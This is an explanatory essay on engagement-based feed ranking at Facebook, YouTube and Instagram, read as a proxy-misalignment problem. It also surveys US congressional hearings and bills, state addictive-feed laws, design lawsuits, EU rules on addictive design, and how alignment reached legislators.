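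The formula took account of a comment's length and the relationship between the users, but not the comment's tone. A comment was significant if it had at least five "tokens", which are roughly words. "Congratulations!" under a photograph of a baby would be too short, while "You should be ashamed of yourself" would qualify. Even from a stranger, the insult would earn 9 points (30 × 0.3), as much as nine likes at full value.

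Facebook had also found in its survey that many people cared little about having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. The company still counted a reshare with no added text as equal to five likes.

### More comments and more anger

The change succeeded by its own measure. Hagey and Horwitz report that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day, while time on the platform declined. But according to an internal note that Metz describes, time in the News Feed rose. Both could be true if people spent more time in the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook, or the documents may cover different periods.

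Users found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, as Facebook had hoped. But when its data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had become worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed had lost traffic because of the change, so Peretti had a motive to complain.

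In November 2018, Facebook's own researchers similarly found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative, and that the pattern extended to 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is only a correlation, and a shocking story might attract both clicks and angry comments. The researchers nevertheless warned in their memo that some publishers would exploit the pattern in ways that hurt their audience.

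Political parties told Facebook that its new ranking had led them to post more negative content. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Politicians may want to blame an algorithm for their own tactics, and a Facebook spokesman said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. But researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

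In the usual account of Goodhart's law, a system searches a fixed pool of posts for whatever scores highest. In these complaints, the people writing the posts also changed the pool. A proxy can become less reliable even if the company never improves its software, because people learn what it rewards and make more of it.

### A bad proxy or a protected business?

The alignment account explains the episode without assuming bad faith. Facebook wanted to improve well-being, could not measure it directly, and counted interactions instead. Stray and colleagues noted in 2021 that the new measure was an explicit proxy for well-being, and that Facebook had published nothing about whether well-being improved. The research Zuckerberg cited was about people keeping up with one another, so it gave little reason to expect the same benefit from provoking strangers into longer comments.

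The internal documents also show a commercial motive that Facebook didn't publicize. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and employees feared that users would eventually leave. If this was the motive, Facebook accepted a drop in time spent on the platform to keep its users from leaving.

The clearest evidence for the commercial reading comes from India. In April 2018 Facebook found that the new ranking was reducing the number of daily Android app users there. Staff wrote that the company could make up the loss by relying less on meaningful interactions and recommending more videos. By the end of September it was showing more video in 11 countries. Zuckerberg had said in January that passive video was bad for people, and that concern presumably applied in India too.

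Facebook's response to proposed fixes is harder to interpret. It ranked posts higher if it predicted that they would draw comments and shares as they passed down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it had "a material tradeoff" with meaningful interactions.

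He may have been protecting revenue, or he may have still believed that the score measured something good for users. Facebook had chosen one number to measure both well-being and commercial health, so a refusal to lower it fits either motive. But by 2020, Facebook's own staff had been warning about the score for more than a year.

Facebook was more willing to act when the change did little harm to engagement. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* revealed that, since 2017, Facebook had counted every reaction emoji, including the angry face, as five likes. It later cut the angry face to 1.5 likes, and in autumn 2020 to zero. The last cut had no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blog summary of the *Post*'s report. Staff had considered 0.5 instead of zero, and had asked the communications team which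 number would be easier to defend in public.

So a bad proxy probably explains how the problem began, but Facebook's business better explains why the company corrected it so selectively. Time spent also remained in the company's plans, although Zuckerberg has testified that it was a major goal until about 2017 and that Facebook has focused on other measures since, as Lee (2026) reports in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*. At a trial in Los Angeles, a lawyer showed jurors a 2022 document projecting that average daily use of Instagram would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. KQ2 also describes a document in which Mosseri, by then head of Instagram, said his "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent.

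A projection is not necessarily a target. According to the Daily Journal, Zuckerberg told the court that time spent was a "proxy" for whether people found the platform valuable, which is much the same reasoning Facebook had questioned in 2018. The comparison with TikTok fits Harris's description of a race for attention.

### YouTube asks for stars

YouTube has revised its target more than once. It began by treating clicks as a sign of satisfaction, but found that viewers clicked on videos that didn't contain what the title promised. It added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 post by one of its engineers, YouTube conceded that watch time was flawed too. The engineer gave the example of sometimes staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

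YouTube began asking some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts time spent watching a video as "valued watchtime" only if the video gets four or five stars. A model trained on these ratings predicts how everyone else would rate videos, and YouTube checks the model's predictions against ratings left out of the training.

Suppose a typical viewer watches a gossip video for 10 minutes and a cooking lesson for 6, and that 30% of viewers would give the gossip video at least four stars, compared with 80% for the lesson. The gossip video ranks higher by watch time, but the lesson ranks higher by valued watch time, with 4.8 minutes (80% of 6) to the gossip video's 3 (30% of 10).

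YouTube has said little about what the surveys achieved, and the effects it does report come from other changes. When it demoted salacious and tabloid videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. After it began demoting conspiracy theories and similar "borderline" videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they didn't subscribe to. Human evaluators, and software trained on their judgments, identified the borderline videos. Star ratings might have missed some of them because, as YouTube points out, a person can be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

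Viewers also rate one video at a time, so someone could give five stars to each of eight videos and still wish they had gone to bed after the third. Valued watch time would count the whole night as a success, whereas Couchsurfing's formula subtracted the hours people spent on its website. YouTube also kept its older measures when it added the surveys, and Search Engine Journal reports that clicks and watch time remain important.

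### Timers that few people switch on

In the summer of 2018, Apple introduced Screen Time and Google introduced Digital Wellbeing, which show people how long they use their phones and let them set limits. Facebook and Instagram announced their own timers in August. That week, Quartz's *Technology's "Time Well Spent" movement has lost its meaning* complained that a social movement had become "a marketing strategy". It argued that companies were getting credit for cosmetic changes while advertising still rewarded them for holding people's attention. Tarnoff and Weigel had predicted superficial changes of this kind.

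*Digital Addiction* showed that limits can work for people who had joined a study and installed its app. The evidence for the companies' own tools is weaker. Google's figure for bedtime mode, for example, covers only people who turned the mode on.

Few people may use optional tools that limit their time on an app. George Volichenko, a former data scientist at Meta, measured the use of Instagram's "Take a Break" tool, which suggests a 10-minute pause after a long session. He told a court in Oakland that about two in every 1,000 teenage users had taken up such features, according to *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026). Even if all of those teenagers had halved their time on Instagram, total teenage use would have fallen by only 0.1%.

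Volichenko's team wanted to turn the tool on automatically for younger teenagers. He testified that Meta refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Those metrics were how long and how often people used its products. He also said he had been told that his well-being team existed mainly to protect the company in lawsuits. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Mosseri's reply that this was one of many features the company tries to improve over time. Meta turned the tool on by default for teenagers after it launched separate teen accounts in 2024.

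Even so, Instagram would have had little reason to refuse to turn break reminders on for everyone if they made no difference, so its managers evidently expected them to reduce use. That supports the humane-technology critics' view that the interface matters. It also suggests why a company might offer such a tool switched off by default, since it can then answer critics without reducing use.

In August 2026 Meta (2026) agreed with American state attorneys general to set a stricter default for under-18s, a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift. A judge approved the agreement the same day and gave Meta six months to change its products, according to PPC Land (2026). Meta argued that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another, and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules. If Meta is right, teenagers' time on its apps could fall sharply while their total screen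 time barely changes.

### Would subscriptions remove the motive?

Autoplay lengthened Netflix sessions in the Chicago experiment. This suggests that advertising isn't the root of the problem, because if it were, subscription services should have little reason to prolong visits.

A subscription service that shows no ads might still want the extra minutes. In a hypothetical service where 2% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 50 months. If people who watch more are less attached to their other options, and autoplay reduces monthly cancellations to 1.8%, the average stay rises to almost 56 months and the company earns 11% more from each subscriber.

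But the incentive is weaker than under advertising. Someone who already watches three hours a night will probably renew anyway and pays no more for watching four, whereas a service funded by ads earns more from the fourth hour. So subscriptions should give a company less reason to keep heavy users up late, but still a strong reason to turn occasional users into regular ones. If the company gives everyone the same autoplay, it may still keep the heavy users up late.

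A company that pursues viewing time isn't necessarily exploiting its viewers either, since many of the Chicago participants who had turned autoplay off wanted it back. Netflix also differs from Facebook in more than how it earns money. Its viewers choose among films and series and don't see strangers' comments, so its ranking has fewer chances to promote arguments. A fairer test of the business model would compare paying and non-paying users of the same social network, if researchers could assign people to the two groups at random.

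### Feeds without profiles

Users in the EU can also opt out of personalized ranking. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means using data about a person to predict what they will respond to. In principle, the number of people who switch would show how many would rather do without personalized ranking.

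Good figures for Europe are scarce. The nearest substitute is the X trial by Gauthier and colleagues, in which about a quarter of the American participants already used the chronological feed. X users can switch feeds from the top of the screen. Take-up could be far lower where people have to find the option in a settings menu, as the 0.2% for Instagram's break features suggests. Low take-up would therefore be poor evidence that people prefer the profiled feed.

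Some people who try feeds that aren't optimized for engagement will dislike them. Early on, YouTube showed everyone the same popular videos, and not many people watched them. At Facebook, ranking increased the time people spent on the site but fostered worse friendships, according to an internal slideshow described by Gizmodo. The increase in time is consistent with the 2023 trial of chronological feeds.

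A platform that stops using personal profiles can still optimize for engagement. It could put the posts with the most comments at the top of everyone's feed, and quarrels would still rank high.

Meta's 2026 agreement will let American teenagers choose a feed that isn't personalized, and let their parents require it. EPIC, a privacy group, considers this the strongest measure in the agreement but objects that the feed remains optional (*Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*, 2026). It would rather have platforms personalize everyone's feed using only the preferences people have expressly stated, and let adults opt in to a feed based on their behaviour. Such a rule would keep much of what people like about personalized feeds, and companies would have to persuade users to switch engagement ranking on instead of relying on them to leave it on.

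## What legislators and courts did with the humane-technology critique

One of the first remedies to come before the US Senate was a way to switch off personalized ranking. John Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, was drafting a bill to require it when he called a hearing titled "Optimizing for Engagement" for 25 June 2019. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's record, he convened it partly to inform that bill. Legislators have returned to the humane-technology critique many times since, but hearings and failed bills have no legal force, so it matters how far each idea got.

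### The hearing of June 2019

Thune invited Harris, Maggie Stanphill of Google, Stephen Wolfram and Rashida Richardson. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, accepted much of the critique in his opening statement, before Harris spoke. He said that platforms hired the best engineers to make people stay longer, and that algorithms kept users hooked with increasingly extreme material.

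Other senators expressed the same worry. Jon Tester of Montana said his grandchildren's phones were at least as addictive as cigarettes. Richard Blumenthal compared the spread of algorithms to the early days of atomic energy. Ed Markey of Massachusetts said that autoplay coerces children and creates bad habits, and announced a bill against it. The senators disagreed more about political bias. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin complained that Instagram had suggested mostly liberal politicians and news outlets to five conservative members of his staff, and Tester replied that he saw the opposite bias.

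Schatz asked all four witnesses whether platforms' algorithms needed more human supervision. All said yes, including Google's representative, though Wolfram and Richardson wanted to add caveats.

Wolfram doubted that companies could usefully explain what their feeds choose, because machine learning builds the software from examples and the features it finds rarely match any human concept. He was also sceptical of approaches like Thune's. The software can usually infer a withheld fact about a user from other facts, and if the platform withholds everything, the feed can only recommend whatever is most popular, which few people want most of the time.

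One of his two alternatives was to let users choose among independent companies that rank posts. These companies' software would run on the platform's computers to protect users' data, and the platform would pay them a commission.

In Wolfram's other proposal, the platform would still rank the items, but an outside company of the user's choice would write a rule for the results, such as equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning items on average. The platform would build that rule into the objective its system learns to pursue. This is closer to the alignment account because it changes what the system optimizes. It would also be harder to carry out. Wolfram acknowledged that the platform would in effect need a different system for each rule, and that some rules would be impossible to meet because the necessary items don't exist.

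Either way, someone has to define a good feed. When Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about transparency, Wolfram replied that nobody could prevent bad recommendations without first defining "bad". He told the senators that a computer could not do that, so "people like you guys" would have to decide. None of the main bills that followed adopted either of his proposals.

### Three hearings in 2021

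Harris returned to the Senate on 27 April 2021 alongside executives from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Algorithms and Amplification* (2021). The chairman, Chris Coons of Delaware, was milder than the senators had been in 2019. In Rev's *Senate Hearing on Social Media Algorithms Full Transcript April 27* (2021), he says there is nothing inherently wrong with using algorithms to decide what people see. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Dick Durbin of Illinois asked Harris why the United States had been slow to act when the European Union's approach was "apparently bold and innovative".

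When Frances Haugen testified in October, she brought Facebook's own research, which was better evidence than the analogies and outside studies Harris had relied on. Blumenthal, who had sued tobacco companies as Connecticut's attorney general, compared her documents to the files showing that those companies had known their product caused cancer. In the printed record of the hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), Blackburn cites Facebook's findings that 66% of teenage girls and 40% of teenage boys on Instagram experienced negative social comparisons. She adds that what the company called "problematic use" peaked at age 14.

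The tobacco comparison works better for secrecy than for harm. Comparing yourself unfavourably with a celebrity is unpleasant but not a disease, and Facebook's figures don't show how the same teenagers would have felt without Instagram. Haugen's complaint about ranking was more specific. She told Senator Blumenthal that Facebook knew engagement-based ranking could lead children from healthy recipes to content promoting anorexia in a very short time, according to his office's *Blumenthal Questions Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen*.

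By December, legislators were taking up the critique without its founders. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Disrupting Dangerous Algorithms* (2023) records a hearing on 9 December 2021 about "the harms of persuasive technology", at which none of the four witnesses came from the Center for Humane Technology. The subject had also broadened, with the chairman, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, promoting a bill to hold platforms responsible for amplifying content that contributed to terrorism or deprived people of their civil rights.

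One witness, Rose Jackson of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said that companies arguably have a fiduciary responsibility to pursue engagement whatever the consequences, because investors value it. Harris wanted platforms to have a fiduciary duty to their users. By Jackson's account, that would be a large change, because managers who give up engagement for users' sake might currently have to answer to their shareholders.

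### Four bills in Congress

Four bills show how senators tried to turn these complaints into rules.

| Bill | Main rule | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| SMART Act (2019) | No infinite scroll or autoplay, and a default limit of 30 minutes a day | Sent to a Senate committee |
| DETOUR Act (2019) | No interfaces that manipulate people into giving consent or data | Introduced in the Senate |
| Filter Bubble Transparency Act (2019) | Users can choose a feed that doesn't rely on data collected about them | Part of a package the Senate passed in 2024 |
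| Kids Online Safety Act | Platforms owe minors a duty of care in designing their products | Passed by the Senate in 2024; the House passed a version without the duty in 2026 |

Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the Social Media Addiction Reduction Technology (SMART) Act five weeks after the 2019 hearing. It was the most literal attempt to write the critique into law. Its stated purpose was to stop practices that "exploit human psychology or brain physiology" and substantially impede freedom of choice (GovInfo, *Social Media Addiction Reduction Technology Act*, 2019). According to LegiScan, the bill would have banned infinite scroll and autoplay, required stopping points after three minutes of scrolling, and required a notice at least twice an hour showing how long the user had spent on the platform that day.

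Senator Hawley argued that the end of a page prompts people to decide whether to continue. Harris makes the same point with his refilling glass. Hawley's office put average social media use at 2 hours and 8 minutes a day, up from 1 hour and 22 minutes in 2012, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces Legislation to Curb Social Media Addiction*. The bill's default daily limit would have cut the average user off after less than a quarter of their usual time. Such a limit is easy to enforce, but the number is arbitrary, and the bill would have applied it even to adults who were content with how they spent their evenings.

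Deb Fischer of Nebraska and Mark Warner of Virginia had introduced the DETOUR Act before the hearing. On services with more than 100 million users, it targeted "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. For children under 13, it would have banned interfaces that cultivate compulsive use, including autoplay that starts without the user's consent. The bill would also have required companies to get users' informed consent before running behavioural experiments on them. That rule might have mattered more than the rest, since companies use such experiments to find out which design keeps people on a service longest.

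Thune introduced his own bill that October. It would have required large platforms to tell users when they ranked posts using data users had not deliberately provided for that purpose, and to let users switch to a version that did not use such data. That version could still use the accounts people chose to follow and the searches they typed, because they provided that information deliberately. Like the European rule on profiling, the bill limited the data used to build a feed but did not restrict ranking by engagement.

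Blackburn and Blumenthal, who had questioned the witnesses in 2019, later wrote the Kids Online Safety Act. Its duty of care would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing features to prevent certain harms to minors, including compulsive use. Harris had told the senators that platforms should have "a fiduciary relationship or a duty of care relationship" with users, as if the two were the same. But a fiduciary has to put the client's interests first, while a company with a duty of care can pursue its own interests as long as it takes reasonable precautions against the listed harms. A carmaker, for example, owes its customers a duty of care but can still try to sell them a more expensive car.

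The Senate passed the bill in 2024, together with a children's privacy bill, by 91 votes to 3. House Republicans then rewrote it at least three times to make it more acceptable to their members and less vulnerable to legal challenges, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 29 June 2026 the House passed a package called the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117, just above the two-thirds that its fast-track procedure required. The House version contains no duty of care (Axios, *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety*, 2026).

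In a 2026 statement from Senator Blackburn's office, Blackburn and Blumenthal said that removing the duty would "maintain the status quo". The Senate Commerce Committee then approved their version by voice vote, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators dismissed the House package as "toothless". Both chambers want a law on children's online safety, but they disagree about the one provision that would make companies responsible for the effects of their designs.

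### State laws on addictive feeds

States went further than Congress. In 2024 New York and California each passed a law against showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both laws define such a feed mainly by its use of information about the user or their device, and both restrict notifications at night. New York's law was to take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finished the rules for checking ages.

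California adopted a stricter law on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1709. It bars platforms from giving users under 16 any "addictive feature". The term covers addictive feeds and autoplay, and the attorney general can extend it to other features. MediaPost's *California Lawmakers Pass Ban On 'Addictive' Features* (2026) calls the law an outright ban on recommending content to that age group by algorithm. Platforms must either remove these features from a child's account or delete the account.

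Rijo (2026), in *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds*, quotes the definition of addictive features: "psychologically exploitative features intended to maximize engagement that foreseeably lead to compulsive use". The legislature may have meant this as a description of feeds and autoplay, in which case a prosecutor only needs to show that a child received one. If the words are instead conditions, the prosecutor also has to prove what the company intended and what it could foresee, and the company could defend a personalized feed by showing that it optimizes for something other than engagement.

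The definition of an addictive feed is more concrete. It covers users' posts that a service selects or orders using information associated with the user or device, with exceptions for private messages, some search results and content the user has explicitly requested. A prosecutor could check this by examining the software, without measuring compulsion. But the definition also covers some feeds that alignment researchers would like to see. A feed ranked by the values a 15-year-old has chosen also uses information about that user, and it's unclear whether choosing some values counts as an explicit request for the posts that follow.

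Penalties run up to $25,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $50,000 for a knowing one. A platform that negligently showed a prohibited feed to 10,000 children could owe up to $250 million. Only the attorney general and local prosecutors can sue, so parents have to persuade an official to act. The law relies on a separate age-checking law that had not yet taken effect when Newsom signed this one.

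All of these laws must satisfy the First Amendment, since choosing what to publish is a form of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as protected expression when the platform applies its own standards for content. The justices left open whether that protection extends to a feed that responds only to how users behave. Much engagement ranking comes close to this description, and companies that insist their feeds merely give people what they want make it harder to argue that those feeds express the companies' own views.

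In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's 2024 law stand after NetChoice, a technology trade group, challenged it. The judges thought that whether a personalized feed is expressive depends on the facts of each platform. They blocked a rule hiding like counts from minors by default, because it singled out speech by its content. Harris had listed likes among the techniques that hook people, but a like count is also information, and American courts are reluctant to let a state hide it. The 2026 law may be more vulnerable than the 2024 one, because a state that bans a feed outright can't say it is only helping parents decide.

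### Suing over the design

A person who sues a platform in the United States usually has to get past Section 230, a 1996 provision that stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. When Dan Sullivan of Alaska asked in 2019 whether Google was a publisher or a technology company, Harris suggested a new legal category in between, for companies that don't write the content but recommend it hundreds of millions of times. Congress has not created that category, so lawyers have looked for claims that don't depend on the content.

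Suppose a 15-year-old called Ana develops an eating disorder after months on a video app. Her lawyers could make three different claims:

1. The app showed her videos that praised starvation. This blames the company for what other people said, so Section 230 will probably defeat it.
2. Autoplay and late notifications kept her awake until 3 a.m., and the company knew the danger and didn't warn her. This treats the app as a defective product. The company could fix the defect without removing or changing anyone's video.
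3. The ranking system led her from recipes to starvation videos. The company's software chose the videos, but they harmed her because of what was in them.

The second claim is the most likely to succeed in court. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car travelling at over 100 miles an hour. The parents objected to the filter, not to anything a user had posted, so Section 230 did not protect Snap.

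Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations. In 2024 one federal appeals court let a mother sue TikTok for recommending a dangerous choking challenge to her daughter, because it regarded the recommendations as TikTok's own speech. Another ruled for Facebook the following year in a case about radicalization. Treating recommendations as a company's own speech takes them outside Section 230, but may give them First Amendment protection. For now, it's safer for plaintiffs to sue over the features that critics of persuasive design object to than over the content a feed recommends.

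A Los Angeles jury accepted such an argument in 2026 and ordered Meta and YouTube to pay $6 million to a young woman who said that using their apps since childhood had damaged her mental health. The judge upheld the verdict in June, and an appeal followed in July. The sum is tiny for either company, but this was a test case for many similar claims, and 1,000 awards of that size would total $6 billion.

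The verdict is consistent with the small average effects in the deactivation trials, since a few people can be seriously harmed even when the average effect is small. But the jury only had to decide whether these companies were probably responsible for one woman's injuries, not whether the design harms teenagers in general.

New Mexico's attorney general instead accused Meta of breaking the state's consumer-protection law by misleading people about how safe its apps were for children. Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, testified at the trial. In March 2026 the jury found against Meta and set penalties of $375 million. A case like this depends on how what a company told the public differed from what it knew, so internal documents can matter more than any theory of addiction.

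Meta's August 2026 agreement with state attorneys general will probably change its products more than either verdict will. A jury can award money, but the agreement specifies default settings for teenagers and doesn't depend on an appeal.

### "Addictive design" in European law

The European Commission can already use the EU's Digital Services Act against these features. The Act requires platforms open to minors to take proportionate measures to keep them safe, and the largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors, recommending that platforms turn off by default features that can contribute to excessive use.

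Early in 2026 the Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law through addictive design. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system, as Galissaire (2026) reports in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*. The Commission thus treated the interface and the ranking as parts of one problem. But a preliminary finding only sets out the Commission's case. TikTok can reply or offer changes, and it pays nothing unless the Commission makes a final decision.

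The Commission's other recent actions about minors concern different failings. Its preliminary finding against Meta in April was about children under 13 getting onto Instagram and Facebook, and four more findings were about pornography sites. The Commission is still investigating how Snapchat protects minors.

In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which is unrelated to the American bill of the same name. It would turn parts of the guidelines into binding rules for social media, video platforms, games and AI chatbots. Children under 13 generally could not have their own social media accounts. Those aged 13 and 14 could have a "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises, with limits on screen time. Platforms would have to apply the design rules to each user unless they had established that the user was over 18.

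The Digital Fairness Act, a consumer-protection proposal, followed in November. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, which create legal obligations. Neither is law yet, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text.

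Article 9 of the KIDS Act contains the main rule on social media and video platforms. In Galissaire's summary, companies must not design or run them in ways "intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors". The article lists examples: autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back, rewards for posting or livestreaming, and mechanisms that take benefits away from users who don't return regularly.

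California and the EU would treat the same products quite differently:

| Product shown to a 15-year-old | California's 2026 law | Article 9 of the KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Endless feed ranked by the user's predicted clicks | Prohibited | Listed |
| Endless feed ranked by values the user chose | Unclear | Listed |
| Endless feed, the same for everyone, ranked by comments | Not an "addictive feed" | Listed |
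| Streak that resets after a missed day | Not named | Listed |

California's definition of a feed depends on the use of personal data, while the European list depends on pressure to return and the absence of breaks. The European test is closer to Harris's argument about stopping cues, and it would cover a feed that fosters quarrels without using anyone's profile. Neither test depends on whether a system ranks posts by engagement or by something better, although the KIDS Act has separate rules for recommender systems.

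The list makes Article 9 much easier to apply. An inspector can check whether a feed ever pauses, though lawyers will argue about whether a five-second countdown is a "meaningful" break. The list also partly addresses ITIF's complaint that "excessive" use could describe books and television, since a novel has no notifications or penalties for skipping a day.

A regulator would have to apply the general wording to a feature that isn't on the list. A platform could test whether the feature is "likely to encourage" more use by switching it off for a random half of its 15-year-olds and comparing the two groups. Suppose those with the feature spend 70 minutes a day on the app and those without it spend 55. The feature adds 15 minutes, but the experiment cannot show whether those minutes are excessive.

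The benchmark could be the amount of time users would have chosen in advance. If teenagers with the feature could easily set their own limits, as in the *Digital Addiction* experiment, and their average use then fell to 60 minutes, at least 10 of the 70 minutes were probably unwanted. This is a fairer measure than a number chosen by a legislator. It is weaker for children, though, because a 13-year-old might choose five hours, and legislators would then need to decide whether the child's judgment or the parent's counts.

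### The Center's part and the child-safety groups' part

The Center's influence is easiest to document in what legislators heard. Harris testified at two of the four Senate hearings described here, and Raskin testified in New Mexico. At the 2019 hearing, Markey described a bill, endorsed by the Center, for a five-year, $95 million research programme on technology's effects on children. Google also endorsed the bill, so the Center's endorsement is little evidence of whether it could win a fight with the industry.

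The critique's influence on the wording of bills is harder to establish. Hawley's bill reads like Harris's testimony, but similar language doesn't show that Harris influenced it, and the idea of a stopping cue was widely known by then. Thune was working on his bill before he heard from Harris, and Fischer and Warner had already introduced theirs.

Child-safety groups and parents did more of the visible campaigning for particular bills. The Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood backed Hawley, as TheBlaze reported in *Hawley unveils latest plan to take on Big Tech*. At the Haugen hearing, Blumenthal said parents had contacted him about eating disorders, bullying and suicide, and he entered a letter from 52 attorneys general into the record. Children's safety advocates were among those who objected when the House dropped the duty of care in 2026, according to *Kids' safety package wins House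 approval* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office.

Legislators also narrowed the critique as they adopted it. Harris's complaint was about everyone's attention, and the SMART Act and Thune's bill would have covered adults, but the state laws on feeds protect only minors. His larger remedies, a fiduciary duty to users and an end to the advertising model, appear in none of them. California's two feed laws don't help an adult who can't stop scrolling, whereas an adult in the EU can at least ask for a feed that doesn't use a profile.

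## Why legislators heard this critique before they heard about alignment

Strictly speaking, alignment reached the US Senate first. On 30 November 2016, two and a half years before the hearing on persuasive technology, another subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Sen. Ted Cruz's office described it as Congress's first hearing solely about AI (*Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*). At least two of the five witnesses brought up alignment or research on it.

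The two ideas differed more in how legislators responded to them than in when legislators first heard of them. Five weeks after the 2019 hearing, a senator introduced a bill to ban infinite scroll. Alignment did not receive comparable attention in the Senate until 2023.

### What legislators heard before 2023

Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research lab in Redmond, told the 2016 hearing that as AI systems gain autonomy, the values behind their decisions should be aligned with those of people and society. In *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), he gave the example of a self-driving car weighing its passengers' safety against that of pedestrians. In a separate passage, he warned that AI could influence people's beliefs and behaviour without their noticing. Neither passage mentions social media.

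Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, which was then a non-profit research company, referred the senators to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out a plan for safety research. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he compared AI to the internet, whose builders had treated security as an afterthought. But he asked the government only for research money, public contests to measure progress, and meetings between industry and a federal subcommittee. Horvitz made similar requests, and he thought any formal standards should come from industry and not impede innovation.

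The senators had other interests. The Register (2016) reported that they asked the witnesses how to keep the United States ahead of its competitors. According to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016), they seemed particularly interested in removing barriers to innovation.

California's legislature went further in 2018, at least on paper, by passing a resolution that endorsed the 23 Asilomar principles. AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers had drawn these up at a meeting in January 2017. The tenth, "Value Alignment", is that designers of highly autonomous AI systems should make sure the systems' goals and behaviour stay aligned with human values. The resolution had 73 sponsors, according to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018), and passed the state senate unanimously, according to the Future of Life Institute's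 *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018).

The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) was easy to support because it required nothing of anyone beyond having a clerk send out copies. In it, the legislature "expresses its support" for the principles as guiding values. It lists the question of which values AI should be aligned with among the "thorny questions" that need research funding. The text names no company, product or penalty, so nobody could have used it to decide whether Facebook's feed was breaking a rule.

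In 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a major political subject, the California Assembly voted 74 to 0 for a nearly identical resolution. Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) lists the resolution's referral to a state senate committee as the last action. These votes show that legislators approved of alignment, but not that they would give up anything to achieve it.

### From ChatGPT to a proposed ban

On 25 July 2023 three people who worked on alignment testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. They were Stuart Russell; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI; and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and lead author of the paper Brockman had cited seven years earlier. In the committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Bengio defines alignment as ensuring that AI systems "act as intended, in agreement with our values and norms". He told the senators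 it was one of four things governments should work on, along with who has access to powerful systems, how intelligent the systems are and how much they can do in the world.

Russell gave the Senate the alignment account of feeds. He used social media algorithms as his example of machines with the wrong objective, and said they had learned to maximize clicks by manipulating users and polarizing societies.

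Russell claimed more than he could show. His written testimony (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*) bases the claim about manipulation on theory and simulations, and the link to polarization on "common sense". He adds that secretive companies had made large-scale experiments impossible. That same year, Guess and colleagues published a very large experiment on feeds, carried out with Meta's cooperation.

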